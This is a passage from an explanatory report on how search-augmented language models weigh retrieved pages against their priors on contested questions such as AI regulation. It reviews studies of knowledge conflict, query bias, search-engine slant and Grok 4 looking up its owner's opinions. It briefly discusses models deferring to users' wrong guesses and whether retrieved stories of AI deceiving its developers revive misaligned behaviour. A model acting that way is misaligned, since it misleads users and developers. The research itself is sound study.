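The models were also less likely to accept an altered passage the further it strayed from their prior. For facts, this is a sensible defence against misprints and hoaxes. On AI risk, though, widely different positions can all be genuine, as the researchers' estimates were. A model whose prior is near 10 percent might treat a researcher's estimate of 70 percent as a mistake or a provocation, much as GPT-4o treated 300 milligrams. A reader can think the estimate belongs in the answer without agreeing with it.

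Wu and colleagues also compared a strict instruction to rely only on the passage with a looser one to consider the passage but "use your reasonable judgment". Under the looser instruction, the model adopted the passage less often, and its adoption fell more steeply as its confidence rose. A company can therefore change how much a model's prior influences its answers by editing a sentence that users never see.

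Comparing a model's confidence with and without a passage can partly protect it from false information, but can also make it less likely to adopt correct views it was not taught. Wu and colleagues tested a method that adjusts for models' generally higher confidence when given a passage, then keeps the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage roughly quadrupled from a low starting point. The test contained many more false passages than a normal search would return, so the method's overall benefit may be smaller on the web.

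### When the pages disagree

A search on a contested question rarely returns a single page. Adding merely related documents can make a model less likely to use a correct passage. When Wu and colleagues added four such documents, Claude Opus's use of the correct passage fell from 90 to 78 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 90 to 87 percent. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models passages that contradicted each other.

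Earlier experiments had found that models stick to what they remember when a passage contradicts it. Xie and colleagues suspected that this was because the passages were incoherent. Researchers had typically made them by swapping a name, which could produce a text that called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues instead asked each model a question and had it write out its answer with supporting background. They then chose a rival answer of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting it. They kept only cases in which both passages clearly supported their answers and the model repeated its original answer after reading its own background, which left cases where the model held that answer fairly firmly.

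Their measure was the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c},$$

where $f_m$ is the number of times the model chose the answer from its memory and $f_c$ the number of times it chose the rival. The models could also choose "Uncertain", which the ratio leaves out. These are the results for three of the eight models, on questions about people, places and works:

| Passages supporting the model's memory | Passages contradicting it | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 (70B) |
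|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0% | 86.2% | 72.9% |

When every passage contradicted their original answer, the models almost always abandoned it, but a single supporting passage made them more likely to keep it. GPT-4 kept its answer in only 8.9 percent of cases when there were two passages and both contradicted it, but in about half of cases when two contradicted it and one supported it. Not every model favoured its memory, since ChatGPT favoured the rival answer when there was one passage for each.

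Doubling the evidence while keeping it balanced moved all three models further towards their memory on these questions. If that carried over to policy questions, reading more pages from both sides would strengthen a model's prior. But on a second set of true-or-false questions, which needed several steps of reasoning, GPT-4 and ChatGPT barely moved when the evidence doubled, so the effect may depend on the kind of question.

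Some of this may be reasonable, although Xie and colleagues call it confirmation bias. On the reasoning questions, GPT-4 kept its answer in 72.8 percent of the evenly split cases. It had answered 77.3 percent of the full set correctly from memory, so relying on its memory in a tie was not obviously a mistake. Additional passages also shifted its odds of keeping its answer by about the same factor, whichever side they supported. Going by the published ratios, a second supporting passage multiplied those odds by 2.9, and a second contradicting passage divided them by 3.1.

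On the questions about people and places, the same calculation gives 5.3 for a second supporting passage and 1.9 for a second contradicting one. GPT-4 had answered only 50.8 percent of that full set correctly, so it relied more on its memory where its memory was less reliable. The comparison is imperfect because some passages came from Wikipedia and others from ChatGPT, and one source may have been more convincing than the other.

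A model can be right about the wording of a bill, but no answer key shows how often its general attitude to AI regulation has been correct. On a question like whether governments should limit AI training, it therefore has no accuracy score, such as 77 percent, to justify breaking ties in favour of that attitude.

Two other results matter for a search-augmented assistant. GPT-4 kept its answer from memory more often on popular subjects, and did so about 80 percent of the time on the most popular ones. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. Google's PaLM 2 kept its answer 39 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72 percent when the contradicting one did. Order barely affected GPT-4, which kept its answer 61 and 63 percent of the time.

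Companies have since replaced every model in these two studies and trained the newer ones to search and to deal with sources, so the percentages shouldn't be used to describe current assistants. Finke and Casper's work makes it at least plausible that priors still matter in newer models, because the models they tested read a critical article in full and still treated their own makers more gently.

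### Receptive models and resistant ones

Together, these experiments suggest that search should most easily restore missing information when a model has no firm view and the retrieved pages mostly agree. News that the model was not trained on fits this description, as does a proposal that a filter removed from the training text, provided that the search finds several accurate accounts of it.

Search is less suited to correcting a model's slant on the AI debate as a whole. A neutral search about limits on training returns pages from several sides, so the model can find support for almost any slant it already has. It can accept the pages that contradict that slant as reports of what some people think and still build its answer around a page that agrees.

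How training made a view rare should affect how a model uses that view when a search returns it. The two invented developers reached the same proportion of warnings, one by filtering and the other by upsampling. After a search, the filtered model may be more willing to accept a warning because it has less opposing material to draw on, though it may explain the warning badly. The upsampled model has more background knowledge and perhaps a firmer opinion. Xie and colleagues suggest that models hold on to popular facts because those facts appeared more often in training, and upsampling makes some documents appear more often. Repetition may strengthen attitudes in the same way, but that is a guess.

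A model whose training included little about the case for licensing AI developers can't easily distinguish a fair account of that case from a hostile one. If the first page it retrieves is an opponent's summary, its answer may present the case in a form that supporters would reject, which would not count as covering their view.

These results apply only partly to policy discussions, because the experiments forced a choice between rival answers or counted a single answer as right. An assistant discussing policy usually reports both sides. Its prior would then be more likely to show in which side it presents first, and in which it supports with reasons and which it mentions only briefly. A memorization ratio can't detect these differences in emphasis.

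### Withholding text and supplying it later

If models can read well about subjects they never studied, a developer might deliberately leave some text out of training and provide it only when needed. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, proposes this for scientific knowledge that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. A company would train its model without that knowledge, store the knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The idea suits companies that run their models on their own computers, since anyone who downloads an open model can attach whatever database they like.

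Someone might adapt the proposal to opinions, though it doesn't concern them. A developer worried that accounts of rebellious machines make a model more likely to misbehave could keep them out of pretraining and have the model retrieve them through search when a user asks about AI risk. The user would get current texts with links to check, and the developer would keep whatever benefit the filtering had brought.

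The adapted version lacks some of what makes the original workable. A company that withholds a set of scientific papers knows what it withheld and can put those same papers in the database. With open web search, the model gets whatever a search engine ranks highly for its query, and its prior has already influenced that query. A researcher with a technical question also knows that they need the specialist material, while a member of the public asking about AI policy may not realize that a whole line of argument is missing.

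Control over access would be troubling too. There are good reasons to restrict instructions that could help someone cause harm, but it would be much harder to defend a company deciding which users could see its critics' arguments. Any version of the scheme for political views would therefore have to be open to everyone and switched on by default. Even then, the developer would give up the model's familiarity with the debate, which lets it detect when a page misrepresents a position. The gain is also doubtful, since Tice and colleagues got more from adding positive portrayals than from filtering.

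### Whether the stories bring the behaviour back

If training on stories about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to act them out, reading one in a search result might do the same. Web search could then restore the views missing from the model's training data, but also undo the benefit of withholding those stories.

The mechanism is plausible because the text in a model's context affects how it behaves. Tice and colleagues found that instructing their post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest lowered the rate of misaligned choices. A vivid story in the context might raise that rate. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* also showed that filtering training data does not stop a model from using the withheld information once it is in the context.

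The effect may be smaller than the objection implies, for two reasons. First, a search result is material to report on, not an instruction about how to act, so an assistant summarising an essay about a deceptive machine has no obvious reason to behave like one. Second, even thousands of negative portrayals per question had only a small effect in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, and one article is far less text and leaves the context when the conversation ends. However, text in the context may well have more influence, word for word, than text in training.

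The experiments described so far don't settle whether a model can use views it was not taught. The open-book test scored whether answers were correct, not how a model behaves. In their main experiments, Tice and colleagues varied the training text and the system prompt but did not give the models retrieved stories.

Their published models would allow a fairly simple test. A researcher could give the filtered model the same scenario questions three times: alone, after a retrieved story in which an AI deceives its developers, and after an unrelated article of the same length. If its rate of misaligned choices rose towards the unfiltered model's after the story, but not after the unrelated article, that would mean search can bring back the misaligned behaviour as well as information about the subject. It would be worth repeating the test with a critical essay in place of the story, since an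 essay can argue for limits on AI without depicting an AI that misbehaves. If only the story had an effect, a developer could let search return the whole policy debate and take special care only with fiction, especially in assistants that can send messages or run code while they read.

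## How prior beliefs shape the search itself

In the experiments on knowledge conflict, researchers gave the model the relevant passage. An assistant searching the web has to find its own pages, so its prior beliefs can affect the outcome before it reads any of them.

### Deciding whether to search

Assistants differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The companies' instructions explain only part of this difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-chat's instructions to o4-mini, another OpenAI model, its count fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169.

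A model has to judge whether it can answer from memory or needs to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this judgment with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were textbook questions, such as which treaty regulates trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news that was probably not in the models' training data, such as which metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions but only 1 percent of the textbook questions.

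Some of that apparent self-knowledge came from cues in the wording of the questions. About 58 percent of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 textbook questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it neither searched nor gave a soundly reasoned answer. The two selective models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. These figures are preliminary because the researchers ran each question once and could not check their method of detecting searches against the raw records.

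"Should governments limit the training of more powerful AI?" contains no time word and reads more like the treaty question than the metals question. Adding "given this year's proposals" would probably make a search more likely. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, found that small rewordings dramatically changed whether systems retrieved anything, even when the meaning stayed the same, and that larger models were not correspondingly more stable. Two people could therefore ask the same question about AI in different words and only one get current sources.

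### When confidence prevents the correction

A simple rule shows how a slant can protect itself. Suppose a model searches only if

$$s - c > k,$$

where $s$ is the chance of a good answer after searching, $c$ is the chance the model gives its answer from memory, and $k$ is the cost of searching on the same scale. With $s = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, it searches whenever $c$ is below 0.8. Now suppose that one-sided training text has pushed $c$ up to 0.85, although the remembered answer is good only half the time. Searching would really add 0.4, but the model's own estimate of the gain is 0.05, so it answers from memory. No assistant is known to use such a formula. But any rule that saves searches for doubtful cases will miss errors about which the model feels sure.

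Tests on factual questions give some idea of how often models skip a search they need. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 questions about events from before their training ended. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 102 of them without searching and got 79 percent of those right. On the questions it did search, only 36 percent of its answers from memory had been right. The model was therefore fairly good at judging when it needed to search, but it still gave about 22 wrong answers without checking them. On another 288 questions, where the correct answer had changed since training, the four models searched 87.5 to 93.9 percent of the time. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

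A missing viewpoint is harder for a model to detect than an outdated fact. The New Delhi question mentions a date and a price, and the model can detect that it lacks information about them. A general question about AI limits contains nothing that points to a missing viewpoint. A model can omit the case for licensing AI developers and still be confident, and correct, about each sentence in its answer, because its confidence concerns only what it has written.

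Confidence also isn't the only thing that determines whether a model searches. In the tests by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, Mistral Small failed to search on 152 of 191 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information" even though it could have used its search tool. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar problem in other decisions, where models could often state their uncertainty accurately but failed to act on it, even under severe penalties for error. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Pal and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with their use of a search tool, well-calibrated reports of uncertainty did not necessarily lead to consistent actions. So training a model to admit that it may be missing something about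 the AI debate would not guarantee that it searches.

Developers could make the model search every time. In Kale's tests, a fixed procedure that ran a Google search for each of the 288 questions and gave the model a summary of the top two results reached 85 to 91 percent accuracy. The same models reached 61 to 71 percent with their built-in search. The two set-ups used different search engines, so the decision to search accounts for only part of that gap. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also found that constant searching makes models worse at declining questions that have no answer. Searching every time still seems worthwhile for disputes over AI policy, where the news changes weekly.

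None of these studies reports a search rate for contested questions, let alone for AI policy. But Amani and colleagues found that the rate varies a good deal by topic; travel prompts led to more searches than health prompts.

### Two queries on one question

For the sample question, a model might search for "limits on training advanced AI arguments for and against", which leaves the answer open, or "why limits on AI training would harm innovation", which assumes that limits do harm. A search engine looks for pages that match the query, so the second search returns mostly pages explaining how limits harm innovation. An essay in favour of limits might mention innovation to answer the objection, but it would probably rank lower. The model then reads several pages that agree with one another and with its prior. It may take this agreement as confirmation, although the query would have returned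 such pages whatever the balance of opinion.

The neutral query can also give the model new search terms. If a model has never come across Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to halt AI development temporarily, it can't search for the proposal by name or by the phrases its supporters use. A broad first search may return a report that mentions the proposal, which a narrow search might miss, and the model can then look up the details.

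Amani and colleagues found that, in real conversations, most of the words in an assistant's first query came from the conversation, and later queries drew increasingly on pages the assistant had already found. The model's own knowledge contributed only a small share, though this grew with each round, and the researchers caution that they could not always tell where a word came from. These findings are fairly encouraging because they mean that a user who asks an open question has a good chance of getting an open first query. But a model can still tilt a query by choosing which of the user's words to keep, and adding even one word, such as "innovation", may be enough to tilt it.

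Queries also grew more specific from round to round, as the assistants added dates, places and names. That helps when the first results cover the debate well, but if they all come from one side, later searches may only fill in that side's details.

Bad queries are a common reason that search fails, even on plain facts. Kale examined cases in which models searched and still answered wrongly. On questions whose answers had changed since training, poor queries caused 39 to 47 percent of the failures, while misuse of a good page caused only 7 to 16 percent. Most of the rest came from weak or outdated sources. A second search did not reliably fix the problem. GPT-5 got 81 percent of these questions right when it searched once and 69 percent when it searched twice, probably because harder questions needed a second attempt.

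### A wrong guess from the user

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a belief affects a search. Xiao and Yu built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents. The people and events in them were invented, so no model could know the answers from training. Because a program wrote the documents, the researchers also knew which answer each one supported. They recorded the queries, results, opened documents and final answers of ten models from five companies.

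One experiment used 200 of these worlds. A typical question asked who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three firsthand records from the period supported the correct author, and three later records supported someone else. The model could take up to eight actions. Each action was either a search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or opening one document in full. In one version the user only asked the question, and in another the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

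The table compares the two versions. Counter-evidence means a document supporting the correct author. The arrows run from no guess to a wrong guess. The last column covers only wrong-guess trials in which the model opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Counter-evidence in the results | Counter-evidence opened | Gave the user's wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
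| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% |
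| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% |

Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned too many empty responses.

The two OpenAI models went wrong when writing their search queries. When the user offered a wrong guess, the share of Luna's queries containing the wrong candidate's name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and the share of its searches that returned mostly documents for that candidate rose from 40 to 84 percent. Sol's difficulty was in finding counter-evidence. When it did open some, it never gave the user's wrong answer.

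When Qwen3-Next started with a wrong guess, its search results usually still included the counter-evidence, but it opened that evidence less than half as often as it did without the guess. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often with a wrong guess as without one, but still got more answers wrong. Better search results would not have helped these three models much.

The results for the three larger Claude models suggest that the problem is avoidable. General ability can't be the whole explanation, since Sol is the stronger of the two GPT-5.6 models and lost almost as much as Luna. Searching for the user's candidate doesn't always do harm either. Opus 5 put the wrong name in 29 percent of its queries after a wrong guess, up from 16 percent, and lost nothing measurable. Searching for a claim to check it is sensible if the model also searches for the alternative.

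### Result order and earlier searches

A model also has to choose among the results, and their order can affect its answer even when their content stays the same. In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They changed only the order of the documents for the right and wrong answers. Putting the wrong document first made models adopt the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often. The effect was clear for nine of the ten models, but missing responses made the result for Fable 5 uncertain.

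The effect was largest for MiniMax and smallest for GLM-5, but GLM-5 declined to choose in 89 percent of its trials, so it had few chances to adopt the wrong answer. Opus 5, which did well with wrong guesses, became 26 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 trials but in 43 percent of the others, apparently because it stopped reading too soon.

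When the researchers instead placed the full text of all the evidence in the context, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. By contrast, some of the older models that Xie and colleagues tested were sensitive to order even with the full text in context. The comparison with the search experiment is imperfect, because here the models didn't have to search or open pages. Still, it suggests that an assistant that loads every result in full would depend less on the ranking than one that opens pages one at a time. The search engine ranks pages by its own criteria, so the top result on AI regulation might favour either side, and a model is most likely to stop there if that page agrees with its prior.

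Earlier searches can also keep a model on an unproductive line of search. In a third experiment, the context already contained ten searches that followed a false trail. Compared with an equally long history of irrelevant searches, the false trail made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. For seven, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant history and 23.5 percent after the false trail. Telling the models that someone else had done the earlier searches made no detectable difference. An assistant that spends its first few queries on the costs of regulation might likewise keep searching in that direction, although nobody has tested this on a policy question.

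### From a user's guess to a trained slant

In Xiao and Yu's study, the wrong beliefs came from users' prompts. A slant from pretraining, by contrast, is not stated in the context and may have been reinforced many thousands of times. A model that searches for a user's guess, such as "Maren Corvane", may do so because of deference or sycophancy. Xiao and Yu say their results fit those explanations as well as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

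When the models stated a hypothesis of their own before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5. The only clear effect was the gain, for GLM-5. Models may be less influenced by their own ideas than by their users' ideas. But a hypothesis about an invented author can only be a guess, with no basis in training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has learned a one-sided account of AI policy.

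The search tool may also have exaggerated the damage. It ranked documents by matching keywords, so a query that repeated the user's candidate favoured documents naming that person. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the model's queries reflected a bias toward confirming evidence or merely copied words from the prompt. A search engine that also matches by meaning might return more documents from the other side.

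*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using a game in which the models formed their own hypotheses, with no user or search engine involved. The game follows a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that obey a hidden rule. The player guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, learns whether they obey it, and guesses again. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12. A yes would fit that guess, but it would also fit "any rising numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because a yes would rule the guess out.

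Jhaveri and colleagues counted tests that fit a model's current guess (compatible) and tests that contradict it (incompatible), and divided the second total by the first:

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{incompatible tests}}{\text{compatible tests}}.$$

All 11 models tested favoured compatible tests. In the basic version of the game, their ratios of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Models with higher ratios found the rule more often. Longer reasoning did not by itself produce a more balanced mix of tests. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

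The query about limits harming innovation is much like the test with 8, 10, 12 because it returns a yes whether or not the model's broader view of the debate is sound. But later psychologists pointed out that a compatible test can still expose a wrong guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. The comparison is also limited because number rules have correct answers and carry no political weight. The game shows a habit in how models choose what to test, and that habit plausibly affects their web searches too, though this is unproven.

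### When Grok searched for its owner's opinion

What a model knows about itself can determine what it searches for. In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The visible log showed a web search for Musk's stance and a search of his social network, X, for posts from his account. Grok then answered "Israel".

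The Associated Press also reported the behaviour, in The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it extended to abortion and US immigration. It did not happen every time. Willison relays a case in which another user asked the same question and Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead, then answered "Palestine". Two runs can't show that the query decided the answer, but they show that Grok could search for very different things when asked the same question.

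Grok readily repeated its system prompt to Willison, who found no instruction in it to consult Musk. The prompt instructed the model to do nearly the opposite on controversial topics, by searching for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders". He guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI confirmed much of this on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them.

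Grok behaved very differently when Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support". It ran three web searches and two searches of X, ignored the one-word limit and produced a table of arguments from both sides. The word "you" in "What do you think about limiting AI training?" might similarly lead an assistant to search for the position of its maker, which has a stake in the answer. Users could choose the neutral wording instead with no extra effort.

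xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That removed an unwanted source. It did not tell the model what else to search for, and a model's independent analysis still rests on its training.

### Telling a model to look for the other side

Instructions can work better when they name a task. Xiao and Yu tested two additions to the system prompt on six models, in cases where the user had supplied a wrong guess. One told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

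| Model | Search for evidence against the leading hypothesis | Read a source for each answer seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The first instruction restored nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy and most of Luna's. The second helped less, perhaps because of its wording. A model can only read a source for each answer it has seen, so the instruction can't help with an answer that a one-sided query has kept out of the results. Telling a model to "cover both sides" of the AI debate would have the same problem if the model had seen only one side.

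Opening more counter-evidence did not reliably lead to better answers. MiniMax opened it more often under the first instruction but became less accurate. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening almost no additional counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it weighed the documents it was already reading. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. A company would have to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

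Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In one, the model had to work out a second rule covering all the triples that broke the first. In the other, it had to build a new triple that was opposite to the last one in some respect. Average success rose from 42 to 56 percent among models that reasoned at length before answering, while results for the others were mixed. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models on transcripts of the second method. These models kept some of the benefit without the instruction, including in a different game about which objects switch on a machine. A developer could therefore try to train the habit into a model instead of relying on whoever writes the system prompt to include the instruction.

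The instruction to "search for evidence against your leading hypothesis" needs some adapting for AI policy, since a model asked for an overview may not have a hypothesis. The model could instead list the positions it already knows, then search for informed people who hold none of them. That way, it doesn't have to name the missing view in advance. Nobody has yet published a test of this approach, but Xiao and Yu's method of recording each query, result and opened page would show whether it finds views that an ordinary search misses.

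## What the web and the search engine supply

However well a model words its queries, it can only read pages that the search engine returns. Publishers decide which programs may read their pages, and search companies decide which pages rank first. Retrieval therefore replaces the developer's selection of training text with a selection made by other people, which can have its own slant.

### How a search engine ranks pages

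A search engine uses programs called crawlers to fetch web pages, then stores what they find in an index. Companies keep their ranking methods secret, but a typical system finds candidate pages by matching words and meanings, then ranks the best ones.

*Keyword matching* compares the words in the query with the words on each page. In BM25, the classic formula, a rare word counts for more than a common one, each repetition adds less than the one before, and a match counts for less on a long page. For the query "AI licensing rules", a page that repeats "licensing" will usually rank above a page that describes the same proposal as a permit system. Keyword matching therefore favours whichever side uses the searcher's vocabulary.

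*Embeddings* are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A small model called an embedder produces one list for the query and one for each page, and the engine looks for pages whose lists point in nearly the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers without clear labels. In an invented example with only two, the first number measures how much a text concerns AI rules, and the second measures whether it supports or opposes them. A supportive essay is at (0.8, 0.6) and a hostile one is at (0.8, −0.6). If the embedder places a neutral question at (1, 0), both essays score 0.8. If it places the same question at (0.96, 0.28), the supportive essay scores 0.94 and the hostile one scores 0.60. Supportive pages would then fill the top of the search results, even though the user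 asked a neutral question.

The last step is *reordering*, in which a slower model can compare the query with each candidate in more detail. The engine can also use a page's age, popularity and incoming links. Ranking by links tends to favour established institutions over a new campaign group, and ranking by popularity favours pages people already click on.

### What neutral election queries returned

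The best evidence on whether neutral queries get neutral results comes from searches about elections, not AI. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent automated browsers to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The browsers ran from five European countries and 15 American counties, and typed queries that named no party or politician, such as "european parliament parties". The researchers extracted the parties, politicians and issues named in headlines and web addresses on 4,358 first pages of results.

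To measure the lean, the researchers compared Google's results with the previous election, current polls and coverage in popular news outlets. In Europe, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 32 percentage points above its result in the previous election, 30 above its polling and 17 above its share of news coverage. Press attention therefore explains only part of the gap. The other three search engines leaned the same way.

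In the US, Google's results mentioned the two parties about equally but favoured the issues that matter more to Republican voters. Compared with voter surveys, the results over-represented those issues by 47 points and under-represented issues more important to Democrats by 27. Some of this is due to the economy, which matters to nearly everyone. Excluding it lowered the share of Google's issue results that favoured Republican priorities from 83 to 62 percent. The other search engines were much more balanced.

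These figures measure only visibility, since a headline attacking a party counts the same as one praising it. Most results led to general election sites. Only 7 percent of Bing's European results named a party, politician or political group, so the European percentages describe a small part of what a user would see. Damião and colleagues could not tell whether the lean came from users' clicks, public demand, skilful promotion by the parties or the companies' own choices.

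An assistant may pick up the slant of its search engine. Microsoft's Copilot had web access during the study, and its mix of American issues closely resembled that of the company's search engine, Bing. ChatGPT had no web access, yet in Europe it also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict. When a model's training and its search engine slant the same way, searching will not correct the model.

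### Offsetting a model's lean with its documents

When they lean in different directions, the result depends on how strongly the model responds to what it reads. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured this for politics. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with the help of retrieved documents.) They gave six models 200 questions on disputes such as gun control and the minimum wage, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. A score of −1 meant a completely liberal lean and 1 a completely conservative one. The models answered first from memory and then with the one document that an embedder had ranked highest. Kim and colleagues describe the combination as

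$$R_b = s \cdot E_b + L_b + \epsilon,$$

where $R_b$ is the lean of the final answers, $E_b$ the average lean of the documents that the embedder ranks first, and $L_b$ the model's own lean. The sensitivity $s$ measures how far a change in the documents carries through to the answers, and $\epsilon$ covers everything else, such as a document's quality or relevance.

The ordinary embedder returned documents with an average lean of −0.43. The last column of the table gives the document lean that would have brought each model's answers to a lean of zero.

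| Model | Lean from memory | Lean with a document | Document lean needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral (7B) | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |

Liberal-leaning documents moved all four models towards the centre, probably because the models on their own leaned further left than the documents. But retrieval can also give a fairly balanced model a slant. The same embedder moved Gemma 2 (9B) from −0.14, near the centre, to −0.25.

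Kim and colleagues then retrained the embedder to prefer conservative documents and tested 20 versions with different leans. The lean of the answers rose linearly with the lean of the documents. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the lean of a model with 405 billion. In a further test, however, no version of the embedder brought the lean of Qwen 2 (7B) to zero, because the model leaned so strongly and responded so little to the documents. On politics, the models were also less sensitive to the documents than in a parallel test of whether they named male or female public figures.

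The published figures suggest that the documents' lean explains only part of the change in the models' answers. If the ordinary embedder lies on the fitted line, $s$ is about 1 for the largest Llama and about 0.54 for Mistral, and neutral documents would have left their answers at about −0.04 and −0.29 respectively. Both models had scored −0.81 from memory, so reading any relevant document removed much of their lean.

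That is encouraging for search, but the models were told to choose the better of two answers based on the document. A trained slant has far more room to affect the result when an assistant writes an overview of AI policy. The ratings of the documents' politics were also rough. The model that made them agreed with human judges 60 percent of the time, although the humans agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time.

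To use a counter-biased embedder on AI topics, a developer would need to know which way a model leans and by how much, which isn't obvious. The models Kauk tested did not seem to play down catastrophic risk, so a developer who assumed they did and steered them towards warnings could have given them a slant the other way. Retrieving documents from further down the list may not correct the slant either. When Kim and colleagues picked documents at random from the top eight, the lean barely changed, because most of the eight leaned the same way.

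### Who writes about AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a count of who writes the pages that rank highly in searches about AI risk and regulation. The pages could come mainly from developers, news outlets, academics, campaigners or firms with AI products to sell, and an assistant would start from different material in each case.

The audit of assistants' sources closest to this topic covers politics, health and the environment. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 cited pages from 7,675 sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8 percent of all citations. Within that group, government sites received 33 percent of the citations, Wikipedia 15.2 percent, academic and scientific sites 14.6 percent and social media 8.8 percent. News outlets barely featured. The assistants cited 59.1 percent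 of all the sites only once.

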